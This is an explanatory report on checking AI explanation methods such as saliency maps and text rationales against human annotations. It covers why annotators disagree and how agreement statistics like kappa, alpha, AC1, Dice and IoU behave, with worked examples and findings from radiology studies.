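# Validating explanations of AI models against human annotations when the annotators disagree

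## What does it mean to check an explanation against human annotations?

Most AI classifiers give an answer without the reasons for it, and researchers have built many methods that try to supply those reasons afterwards. In this report, an *explanation* is any output of such a method that is meant to show what a model relied on or what a part of it does. To test an explanation, researchers often ask people who know the subject to mark the evidence themselves, then measure how closely the explanation matches the marks. These people are called *annotators* (in medicine, *readers*), and their marks are *annotations*. The *reference* is the annotation, or combination of annotations, used as the standard.

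A model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A *saliency map*, a heat map of each pixel's influence on the model's output, is brightest over the lower left of the chest. Two radiologists agree that there is fluid. Radiologist A outlines a dense band at the base of the lung. Radiologist B outlines the same band but extends it across the heart's shadow and up into a faint haze, making the region twice as large. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but someone has to decide which outline the map should match before anyone can score how well it matches.

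The question is easy to miss when only one person marks each image. Many of these tests use ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that a single radiologist drew each of its 984 boxes, after seeing the name of the finding.

### What people mark for each kind of explanation

The annotation that matches a saliency map is a region, either a traced outline or a rectangle. Rectangles are quicker to draw but less precise. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, warn that radiologists' rectangles in another chest X-ray collection often include a lot of normal tissue and sometimes miss part of the disease.

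In text, the explanation is usually a *rationale*, the words that a model picks out as the reason for a label, and annotators highlight words in the same passage. Some methods instead give a named concept, such as "blunted angle at the base of the lung", and annotators record whether it is present in each image. An explanation can also describe a component inside the model. For example, someone proposes that one unit of a network responds to words about money, and annotators judge whether that description fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

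An overview by the German research centre DFKI distinguishes two ways of getting such annotations. Some researchers ask annotators to justify a decision, while others reuse outlines or boxes that people drew for a different purpose. The difference matters because an outline of a lesion records where the disease is, but a radiologist may have recognised the disease partly by something else. For example, a large effusion can push the heart and windpipe sideways. A radiologist may well rely on that shift, but would not trace the windpipe when asked to outline the fluid.

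### From heat map to region

A gradient-based saliency method uses derivatives to calculate how fast the model's score for the finding would change with a tiny change to each pixel, or to each position in one of the network's internal layers. Grad-CAM, the usual choice in radiology, weights each channel of a late layer by the average of these derivatives, adds the weighted channels together and sets negative values to zero. An occlusion-based method covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the model and records how far the score drops.

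Grad-CAM-type maps are coarse. In Qiu's experiments they had 7 by 7 cells, and a typical annotation covered 8.2 per cent of the image, or about four of the 49 cells. Maps this coarse cannot follow the edge of a lesion closely, whatever the model relied on.

A heat map also has no definite edge. To compare it with an outline, researchers pick a cut-off and keep only the pixels above it, a step known as *thresholding*. Faruqui and Dubey kept the highest-valued half of the map after trying other fractions. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, used Otsu's method, which looks for the cut-off that best splits the pixel values into a bright group and a dark group. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a third practice, which is to choose for each disease the cut-off that gives the best average overlap with radiologists' outlines on a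 separate set of images. A cut-off chosen that way depends on how the annotators draw, since generous outlines will favour a low cut-off and tight ones a high cut-off.

Two scores then measure overlap. IoU (intersection over union) is the shared area divided by the combined area. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Suppose the X-ray is a grid of squares. A's outline covers 40 squares, and B's covers the same 40 plus 40 more. With a high cut-off, the map's region has 50 squares, with 30 inside A's outline and 20 outside both outlines. With a lower cut-off, the region grows to 100 squares and includes all of A's outline and 70 squares of B's.

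| Regions compared | Shared squares | Combined squares | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map (high cut-off) and A | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Map (high cut-off) and B | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Map (low cut-off) and A | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Map (low cut-off) and B | 70 | 110 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| A and B | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The same heat map fits A's outline better with the high cut-off and B's better with the low one. In the last row, radiologist B's outline scores an IoU of 0.50 against A's, the same as the map with the high cut-off. A score of 0.50 looks mediocre by itself, but it may be as much as a second expert would get.

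Dice can be calculated from IoU (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)), so for a single pair of regions the two carry the same information. But Dice is always at least as high as IoU, so a Dice score from one paper is not directly comparable with an IoU score from another.

Qiu notes that a predicted region ρ times as large as the annotation cannot have an IoU above 1/ρ, however well centred it is. The boxes Qiu obtained from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, had a median size 5.92 times that of the annotation, which limits a box of that size to an IoU of about 0.17.

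It is less clear how much the cut-off matters in practice. Saporta and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs tuned for overlap and reached similar findings. Qiu reports that changing either the cut-off or the rule for drawing a box around the remaining pixels can shift a result by more than most of the differences that papers report between methods. These results are compatible because Saporta and colleagues were measuring a wide gap between saliency maps and radiologists, which can remain after a change of cut-off that would reorder closely ranked methods.

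### Scoring a point, or a handful of words

The *hit rate*, also called the pointing game, is how often the hottest pixel of the map falls inside the outline. If it does on 12 X-rays out of 20, the hit rate is 0.6. This measure needs no threshold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates on 520 findings in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. Grad-CAM on one common network scored 0.575, while radiologists who marked the most representative point scored 0.888.

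Hit rate and overlap can give very different results for the same image. Saporta and colleagues show an effusion where the map's region had an IoU of only 0.078 with the reference, but the hottest pixel was still a hit. In another of their examples, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the representative point fell outside the reference.

A hit is also easier when the target is large. Any point inside A's outline is also inside B's, so a map scores at least as well against B's. Enlarged hearts are the extreme case, since they fill much of the image and always sit in about the same place. The 2026 study found a hit rate of 0.964 for them at one hospital. Qiu found that a box fixed in one position located every enlarged heart under a box-overlap criterion, so locating one is no evidence that a map responds to the particular image.

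For text, the standard score is *token F1*, where a token is roughly a word. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For example, a model labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is a delight" as positive and gives "thin", "acting" and "delight" as its rationale. One annotator highlights the phrase "acting is a delight". The phrase contains two of the model's three words (precision 0.67), and those two are half of the phrase's four words (recall 0.50), so F1 is 0.57. A second annotator has the same reason in mind but marks only "acting" and "delight", which raises F1 to 0.80. Token F1 is Dice applied to words, so it is just as sensitive to how much people mark.

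*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, adds two variants. The first compares whole highlighted passages and counts a match when the IoU with a human passage is above 0.5. The second is for methods that score every word instead of selecting some. It summarises precision and recall across all score cut-offs, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

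None of these scores subtracts the agreement that two careless markers would reach by chance, which takes a different family of statistics.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A high score on any of these measures means that the explanation resembles what people regard as the right evidence. This property is called *plausibility*. It differs from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. If a model has learned to detect effusions by looking for the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map will highlight the tube and score badly against both radiologists' annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that using human-provided labels biases any evaluation towards plausibility, because the labels reflect what people expect the model to do. DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement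 with human rationales as a measure of plausibility, and test faithfulness separately by deleting the rationale and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Later toolkits also measure the two separately. When Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, ran eight explanation methods on film reviews, one method scored best on plausibility and another on faithfulness.

Annotation scores therefore measure plausibility directly. They can indicate faithfulness only if we also assume that a model that predicts correctly bases its prediction on the evidence people had in mind, an assumption DFKI states explicitly.

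### Why annotators differ

Radiologist B's outline was 40 squares larger than A's, and the extra squares may have different causes. Suppose 3 come from the cursor straying past the edge of the fluid, 25 from the part that overlaps the heart, and 12 from the faint haze.

The 3 squares are a *slip*, a mark that the annotator would withdraw on a second look. Some slips come from unsteadiness. *Learning from Disagreement* (2025), a paper on medical outlines, reports deviations of roughly 1 to 5 pixels when one clinician marks the same image repeatedly. Variation between one annotator's judgements on different occasions is called *intra-observer variability*, as opposed to *inter-observer variability*, which is variation between annotators. Other slips are plain errors, which can be common even among careful people. In *CoMAGC*, a collection of annotated sentences about genes and cancer, every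 disagreement on the simplest question was traced to misclicks and misreadings, as were 48 and 69 per cent of the disagreements on two others.

A and B disagree about the 25 squares over the heart because they follow different *conventions*. They may see exactly the same thing there and differ only about whether it belongs in the outline. A rule can settle this. *CheXpercept* (2026), a test of how well AI models perceive lesions, includes a question about effusion outlines with a note that parts overlapping the heart do not need to be considered. The opposite rule would have worked as well. Without a rule, annotators choose their own conventions. In *A small note on variation in segmentation annotations* (2020), volunteers traced cells in images, and for one image the area of disagreement largely coincided with the cell's boundary, apparently because some volunteers counted the boundary as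 part of the cell and others did not. *Rethinking Generalization* (2022) describes a type of abnormal white matter in brain scans that has no universally accepted definition, so some raters include more of it than others.

Annotators of text also have to decide whether to mark all the evidence for a label or only enough to justify it. Many of the original rationales in ERASER included only enough, so DeYoung and colleagues had to collect exhaustive ones for several of the datasets. When rationales are not exhaustive, a model loses precision if it finds a valid reason that the annotator did not mark.

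The disagreement over the remaining 12 squares, which show haze, is a matter of *ambiguity*. Two radiologists who followed the same rule and made no slips could still disagree about them, because the image does not settle whether the haze is fluid. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, give an example from text, in which a speaker complains that a venue is too small because only about forty thousand people squeezed in. Three of five annotators concluded that the venue does not hold many people, and two concluded that it does. More care would not have resolved the disagreement, since "many" has no fixed threshold. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such splits reflect several valid readings and that models should represent them all.

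Each cause of disagreement has its own remedy. A written rule about the heart reduces B's outline from 80 squares to 55, and a second look reduces it to 52. The IoU between A and B rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.77, but no further, because neither a rule nor a second look removes the haze. With the high cut-off, the rule alone also raises the map's IoU against B from 0.30 to 0.40, although neither the model nor the map has changed.

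Published taxonomies divide the causes of disagreement somewhat differently, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, finds that most are specific to one domain. Jiang and de Marneffe's three classes are uncertain meaning, underspecified guidelines and annotator behaviour. The first two correspond closely to ambiguity and convention. The third is broader than slips because it also includes consistent habits, such as accepting a conclusion that adds a small detail missing from the original sentence. Such a habit resembles a private convention, since it recurs from case to case and an instruction could change it.

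Real disagreements are harder to sort than the invented squares. Some of the volunteers in the 2020 note left out mitochondria (small structures inside the cell) that others had marked. They may have overlooked these structures or decided they were something else, and the finished outline is the same either way. The size of a disagreement is not a reliable guide either. *Learning from Disagreement* treats systematic differences between clinicians, often larger than 5 pixels, as valid alternative interpretations, but a clinician who prefers a wide margin would produce the same pattern.

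Changing something and seeing which disagreements go away is more informative. In the CoMAGC project, disagreements caused by a vague annotation scheme or by annotators' background knowledge fell greatly after the team revised its guidelines.

However, annotation guidelines don't cover every question that comes up. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to highlight the facts that bore on the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The lawyers had helped write the instructions and practised on ten cases, but the next forty still raised questions of relevance that the instructions did not cover. One lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words for each alleged violation, and the other 373.

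## Which statistic should measure the disagreement?

The two lawyers' word counts show that one marked more than the other, but we also need a statistic that measures how often they marked the same words. Different statistics can give very different results. For one pair of outlines below, a common measure gives 99 per cent and another gives 43 per cent. Yes-or-no judgements are the easiest place to begin.

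### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose radiologists A and B read 100 chest X-rays and record whether each shows fluid. Both answer yes on 20 and no on 60. Only A answers yes on 5, and only B answers yes on 15. Their *percent agreement*, the share of cases on which they give the same answer, is 80 per cent.

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008) give two reasons in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. First, agreement by chance depends on the number of categories. Annotators who choose at random between two equally likely categories agree half the time, but with three they agree only a third of the time. Second, agreement by chance rises when one category is much more common than the others. If two annotators each label items at random, giving one label to 95 per cent of them and a second label to the rest,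 they agree on 90.5 per cent of the items.

Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this luck. Most have the form

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where P is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

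*Cohen's kappa* is for two annotators and calculates E from how often each uses each category. A answers yes on 25 per cent of the X-rays and B on 35 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75 per cent and no on 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75 per cent. E is the sum of these, 0.575, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53.

As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, E comes from an assumption about how annotators would answer if only chance connected them, not from observation. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, is calculated as if both annotators drew their answers from the same mix, which here is 30 per cent yes. That makes E 0.58 and the coefficient 0.52.

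The gap between 0.53 and 0.52 is trivial, but the reason for it matters. B says yes more often than A, which may be a private convention of the kind described earlier. Kappa includes that difference in E, which partly offsets the disagreement it causes, whereas pi makes no such adjustment. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi and its relatives when researchers want to know whether other annotators with the same instructions would produce the same annotations, as people building a reference for explanations usually do.

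### More readers, missing readings and graded answers

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to any number of annotators by counting the pairs that agree. If four of five readers see fluid on an X-ray, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, so agreement on that X-ray is 0.6. When n readers judge a case and nⱼ of them choose category j, the agreement is the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all categories, divided by n(n − 1). P is the average agreement over all cases, and E is the sum of the squared overall shares of the categories, as in Scott's pi. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. It needs the same number of readings for every case.

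*Krippendorff's alpha* drops that requirement. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

In Krippendorff's alpha, the observed disagreement is the average distance between two judgements of the same case. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two judgements in the whole collection, regardless of annotator or case. Alpha uses whatever pairs of judgements exist, so it suits a project in which each radiologist read only some of the images.

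The researcher also chooses the distance. For plain categories, it is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they differ, and alpha then differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples. For graded answers, the distance can grow with the gap between them. On a scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 4 (definitely present), the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring grades and 16 between opposite ends. *Weighted kappa* similarly counts smaller gaps as partial agreement when there are two annotators.

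The distance can also be defined between regions or sets of words. The outlines of 40 and 80 squares in the previous section are 0.50 apart if the distance is 1 − IoU, and 0.33 apart if it is 1 − Dice. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances produce different alphas from the same annotations, so an alpha for regions is hard to interpret unless the paper states the distance.

For continuous measurements, such as the area of an outline or a confidence from 0 to 100, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*. It estimates the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between annotators and random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six versions. Some measure absolute agreement, and others measure only consistency. If annotator B's areas are always 10 square centimetres larger than annotator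 A's, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is not.

Agreement statistics also differ in whether they describe one annotator or the average of several. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of preference judgements, reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for a panel's mean grade. The higher figure is relevant only if the panel's mean serves as the reference.

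### When the finding is rare

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out that kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) connects the problem to how evenly the annotators' totals divide between the categories. The more lopsided the totals, the higher E, the agreement expected by chance, and the less room there is for agreement above it. Annotators answered yes to one question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* only 11.8 per cent of the time, and kappa for it was 0.411. Those figures imply that the annotators agreed about 88 per cent of the time, while chance alone would have produced about 79 per cent agreement.

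Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. Reliable annotators can tell the categories apart, but people who answer "no" almost automatically will often agree even if they can't. The test of their reliability is whether they pick out the same rare cases.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different baseline for his coefficient *AC1*. He assumed that two annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and he took an even split between yes and no as a sign of frequent guessing. For yes-or-no answers, the baseline is E = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. E is at most 0.5 and approaches zero as the finding becomes rare. For the question with few yes answers, AC1 was 0.846, twice the kappa.

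Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, favour AC1 after comparing coefficients on more than a million possible two-by-two tables. In one of their examples, two raters judge 200 cases. They agree on the common category 180 times, disagree 20 times and never agree on the rare one. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89, and Silveira and Siqueira count kappa's value as a failure. Yet Artstein and Poesio use the same proportions, 95 per cent of answers in one category and 90 per cent agreement, to show why a correction for chance is needed. The design of the comparison also favours AC1, because Silveira and Siqueira judge the coefficients against one that simply rescales percent agreement.

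AC1 has a practical advantage in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But the paper also reports that Vach and Gerke (2023) argue AC1 measures something different from kappa and doesn't correct its flaws. A small calculation supports them. If two annotators each say yes to a random 5 per cent of cases without looking at them, kappa is 0 and AC1 is about 0.90.

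That makes AC1 a poor choice for most annotations of evidence, where the rare category is the one of interest. If two readers mark different small parts of an image, neither has confirmed the other's evidence, even if they left most of the same area blank. For yes-or-no findings, it is safer to report percent agreement and the share of yes answers alongside kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) also advises checking each category separately, since a good overall figure can hide poor agreement on one of them. The same advice applies to named concepts, many of which appear in only a few images.

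### The background in an image

Outlines have the same prevalence problem when every pixel is treated as a yes-or-no case. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, two readers each mark 100 pixels, and 60 of those pixels are the same. Someone then crops the image to a 200-pixel area that includes every pixel either reader marked.

| | Whole image | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked by both | 60 | 60 |
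| Pixels marked by only one | 80 | 80 |
| Pixels marked by neither | 9,860 | 60 |
| Percent agreement | 99.2% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.596 | 0.20 |
| AC1 | 0.992 | 0.20 |
| Dice | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Percent agreement on the whole image is almost meaningless, because the readers would reach 98 per cent even if their marks did not overlap at all. AC1 would also be 0.98 in that case. Kappa gives a sensible value for the whole image but falls by two thirds in the crop, although neither outline has changed. Dice and IoU ignore the pixels that both readers left blank, so the crop cannot affect them.

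A formula from Artstein and Poesio explains why kappa and Dice nearly coincide on the whole image. If both readers mark the same number of pixels,

κ = d / (d + e) − e / (1 − d − e)

where d is the share of pixels that both marked, and e is the share that one particular reader marked alone. The first term is Dice, or the probability that a pixel one reader marked was also marked by the other. The second is the probability that a pixel one reader left blank was marked by the other. On the whole image, d is 0.006 and e is 0.004, which gives 0.600 − 0.004 = 0.596. In the crop, d is 0.3 and e is 0.2, which gives 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. As blank background grows, the second term vanishes and only Dice remains.

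Kappa approaches F1 (the same quantity as Dice) as the number of shared negatives grows, even when the annotators' marks differ in size. In a demonstration by Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, two raters share 227 positive answers and disagree on 81 cases, so F1 is 0.849. With 192 shared negatives, kappa is only 0.675. When Evans raised the number of shared negatives to about 40,000, kappa rose towards 0.849.

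Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) showed in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* that ordinary kappa can't be calculated for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, because it requires the number of phrases that neither annotator marked, which is unknown. They recommended using the average F1 between pairs of experts instead, because kappa approaches it as that number grows.

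This result is sometimes explained wrongly. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) repeats the suggestion that kappa equals F1 because chance agreement is zero. Chance agreement over the whole image above is 98 per cent, although the probability that both readers mark a given pixel by chance is close to zero, at 1 in 10,000. The distinction matters because researchers often compare a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa, which is fair only when the background is large.

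Published studies use different frames. *Evaluation of variability in target volume delineation for newly diagnosed glioblastoma* (2015), which compared radiotherapy outlines of brain tumours, counted only the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that at least one panel of doctors had selected. A frame like this would give the two readers above a Cohen's kappa of −0.40, but its effect on the paper's own values is hard to judge because the paper's kappa uses an unusual definition of observed agreement. Conversely, adding a page of text that nobody highlights raises a kappa calculated word by word.

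Dice avoids these problems but makes no allowance for marks that always fall in the same place. Alpha with an overlap distance does. Suppose two readers' outlines of enlarged hearts have an average IoU of 0.85, but outlines from two different patients average 0.75 when laid over each other. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40. For small nodules scattered through the lungs, the two averages might be 0.50 and 0.02, which gives an alpha of 0.49. Alpha is higher for nodules even though the readers overlap much less, because more of their overlap depends on having looked at the particular patient.

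The large number of pixels also makes the statistic look more precise than it is. Neighbouring pixels tend to be marked or left blank together, so 10,000 pixels from one patient amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent observations. Researchers can get a confidence interval that accounts for this by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing whole patients at random, with replacement, and recalculating the statistic each time. Formulas in standard software are not always reliable. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals.

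### What overlap scores miss

The same small difference between two outlines lowers an overlap score more for a small lesion than for a large one. If two readers draw the same 4 by 4 pixel square but one places it one pixel to the side, Dice is 0.75. For a 40 by 40 pixel square, the same shift gives 0.975. But when an image contains several lesions, missing a small one barely lowers the score. A reader who outlines a 1,000-pixel lesion exactly but overlooks a 16-pixel one still gets a Dice of 0.99, even if the small lesion matters more to the patient.

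These scores also don't measure how far apart two edges are. If A marks a square of 20 by 20 pixels, B could mark the same square with an extra rim one pixel wide, or with a spike one pixel wide and 84 pixels long. Both add 84 pixels, so Dice is 0.90 either way. The *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, is about 1 pixel for the rim and 84 for the spike. A single stray point can determine the Hausdorff distance, so many studies use an average distance or a high percentile instead. These measures are useful for comparing annotators but not very informative about coarse saliency maps.

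Annotators can also agree that something is present but disagree about where it is. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, analysed whole-body MRI scans of 84 children, on which two radiologists had independently listed every lesion they found. Kappa was 0.919 for whether a child had any lesion, 0.835 when the body was divided into nine regions, and 0.819 with 95 sites. If each radiologist finds a different lesion in the same child, they agree in the first calculation but disagree in the last.

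Carpentier and colleagues also propose a statistic that needs no division into sites. It applies the Dice formula to lesions instead of pixels, dividing twice the number of lesions both radiologists found by the sum of their totals. The radiologists in the study agreed on 173 lesions and disagreed about 76, so the statistic is 346/422 = 0.82.

Dice is undefined when both annotators leave an image blank, because it becomes zero divided by zero. Some researchers drop these images, and others score them as 1, which can raise the average considerably in a collection of mostly healthy patients. It is clearer to report agreement on whether anything is present first, then the overlap in images that both annotators marked and the number of images that only one marked.

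Text has a similar complication, because two annotators may highlight the same words while one treats them as a single reason and the other as three. Token F1 is then perfect despite this difference. James describes a coefficient, *gamma*, that finds the best pairing between the two annotators' passages and then measures chance-corrected agreement on their positions and labels.

### How high is high enough?

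Papers often interpret kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

Scales for interpreting kappa differ. In Silveira and Siqueira's comparison of three, a kappa of 0.77 is "substantial" according to Landis and Koch, "good" according to Altman and "excellent" according to Fleiss. Krippendorff was stricter than all three, and Artstein and Poesio quote his view that even 0.80 is "a pretty low standard". A value of 0.65 could therefore be called good in a medical journal but fall below the usual threshold in content analysis.

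The verbal labels also depend on choices unrelated to the annotators. Cropping the image above changed the label for agreement between the same two outlines from "moderate" to "slight". In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), agreement between one rater and a senior colleague was "substantial" by kappa (0.63) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.885). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) advises against applying the scale to AC1. Dice and F1 have no accepted scale, and the large-background argument does not provide one, because their values still depend on the size of the lesions and the annotators' tolerance for near misses.

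A fixed cut-off for kappa can even accept the worse of two references and reject the better one. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume that annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. Two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both categories equally common, have a kappa of 0.8. About 100 of those 900 agreements are due to chance, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 125, or 13.8 per cent. Five annotators with a kappa of only about 0.64 might all agree on 660 items. Five people guessing at random rarely all agree, so at most 5 per cent of those 660 agreements are due to chance. In this example, researchers who keep only the unanimous items get a reference with a smaller share of chance agreements from the group with the lower kappa.

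The model is simple, and real annotators make mistakes on easy items. But it gives a better test of adequacy than a verbal label, because it takes into account how large a difference the reference has to detect. With the two annotators' 900 items, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two equally good algorithms could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 per cent, by chance. That reference could still distinguish a good method from a very poor one, but not two methods that are 2 per cent apart.

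### Matching the statistic to the annotation

| Annotation | Suitable statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or concept present or absent, two annotators | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi | Percent agreement and share of yes answers |
| The same, three or more annotators | Fleiss' kappa | The same, for each category |
| Graded answers, or missing readings | Krippendorff's alpha | The distance used |
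| Continuous measurement | Intraclass correlation | The version, and whether it describes one annotator or an average |
| Outlined region | Dice or IoU | Boundary distance, and agreement on presence |
| List of separate lesions | Carpentier and colleagues' lesion-level statistic | The rule for deciding that two marks show the same lesion |
| Highlighted words | Token F1 between pairs of annotators | Gamma, if the division into passages matters |

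## How much do radiologists and pathologists disagree?

Pleural effusion, used in most of the examples so far, is one of the easier chest X-ray findings to agree on. Experts disagree much more about other findings and diagnoses, and the same experts can look reliable or unreliable depending on which cases a study includes.

### Findings on chest X-rays

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, studied 735 X-rays from the public collection MIMIC-CXR and 650 from hospitals in Cambridge, a set they call XQA-RR. Two radiologists independently judged each image without the patient's history and recorded each finding as negative, uncertain or positive. The table gives their agreement as weighted kappa, with "uncertain" as the middle grade.

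| Finding | XQA-RR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Lung opacity (any area that looks too dense) | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The senior radiologist who settled the disagreements in the Cambridge set traced many of them to the missing patient history. Consolidation, for example, means that something has filled the lung's air spaces. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever may call a dense patch consolidation, but without that knowledge, one reader might choose "consolidation" and another "lung opacity". Both have seen the same patch and differ about how specific a label to give it, yet kappa can count this as a disagreement about two findings.

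In the Cambridge set, the same two radiologists also labelled the written reports without seeing the images, and kappa rose to between 0.80 and 0.94, with the highest value for consolidation. But when Fytas and colleagues compared the report labels for consolidation with the final labels from the images, kappa was only about 0.22. Agreement on what a report says is therefore not evidence that the report matches what a radiologist would conclude from the image alone. The choice between report labels and image labels can also change which model looks best. For atelectasis, the two sets of labels gave almost unrelated rankings of one family of fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of about 0.21.

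Radiologists seem to agree about as much on REVEAL-CXR, a dataset from the Radiological Society of North America, as they do on effusions in MIMIC-CXR. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) asked 17 chest radiologists to check lists of findings that language models had extracted from the reports of 1,000 X-rays. Three radiologists checked each list, and kappa for whether they fully accepted it was 0.622.

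However, this kappa compares each radiologist with the majority of the three, which includes that radiologist's own vote. When three readers split two to one, one reader disagrees with the majority, but the readers disagree in two of the three pairs. Two radiologists therefore always disagree with each other twice as often, on average, as one disagrees with the majority. If chance agreement is about the same in both calculations, a kappa of 0.62 against the majority corresponds to only about 0.24 between two radiologists.

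Wei and colleagues found the lowest agreement on airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.484 against the majority. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.81 for most other findings. The radiologists started from a suggested list, which may have raised agreement.

### Nodules on CT scans

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans with lung nodules, small rounded lesions that can be early cancers. Four radiologists, from a group of 12, read each scan. They marked lesions independently, then saw one another's anonymous marks and could change their own. *The LIDC/IDRI thoracic CT database of lung nodules* (Armato et al., 2011) reports 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more after this second look. All four marked 928 of them (35 per cent), and only one marked 777 (29 per cent).

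Overlooked lesions are unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, because every radiologist had to inspect every nodule that a colleague had marked. Armato and colleagues presume that a radiologist who still left a lesion unmarked had decided it was not a nodule. The project's leaders deliberately left "nodule" undefined because they doubted that words could define it.

The size limit explains part of the disagreement. Radiologists could also mark a lesion as a nodule smaller than 3 mm. If either kind of mark counts, all four agreed on 1,547 of the 2,669 lesions (58 per cent). The radiologists fell short of full agreement on 619 lesions only because at least one of them thought the lesion was smaller than 3 mm.

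Slips were common too, even though each radiologist had read every scan twice. A later check flagged possible errors in 449 of the scans, such as a stray mark or a lesion that only three of the four radiologists had marked. The radiologist confirmed the flagged mark as intentional in only 25 of those scans. The project corrected the others before publication, so the published marks contain fewer slips than most annotations.

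Because of the remaining disagreement, the number of nodules available for a test depends heavily on how many radiologists must have marked each one. Requiring marks from all four leaves 928 nodules, while requiring a mark from at least one leaves almost three times as many.

### Outlines with and without a clear edge

Radiologists can agree very closely on outlines. *Deep learning models for automatic tumor segmentation and total tumor volume assessment* (Wesdorp, Zeeuw and colleagues, 2023) compared four radiologists' outlines of liver tumors that had spread from bowel cancer, on 41 CT scans of 20 patients. The median Dice ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 across pairs of radiologists.

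These tumours usually stand out from the surrounding liver, which makes agreement easier, but the procedure also increased agreement. The radiologists corrected outlines that the research team had made with semi-automatic software, so two radiologists who left the same acceptable edge alone would agree on it perfectly, even if they would have drawn it differently. One of the four radiologists changed so little in the study's scans that the median Dice score between the drafts and the corrected outlines was 0.99. Each Dice score also covers all the tumours in a scan, so agreement on large tumours can hide disagreement about small ones.

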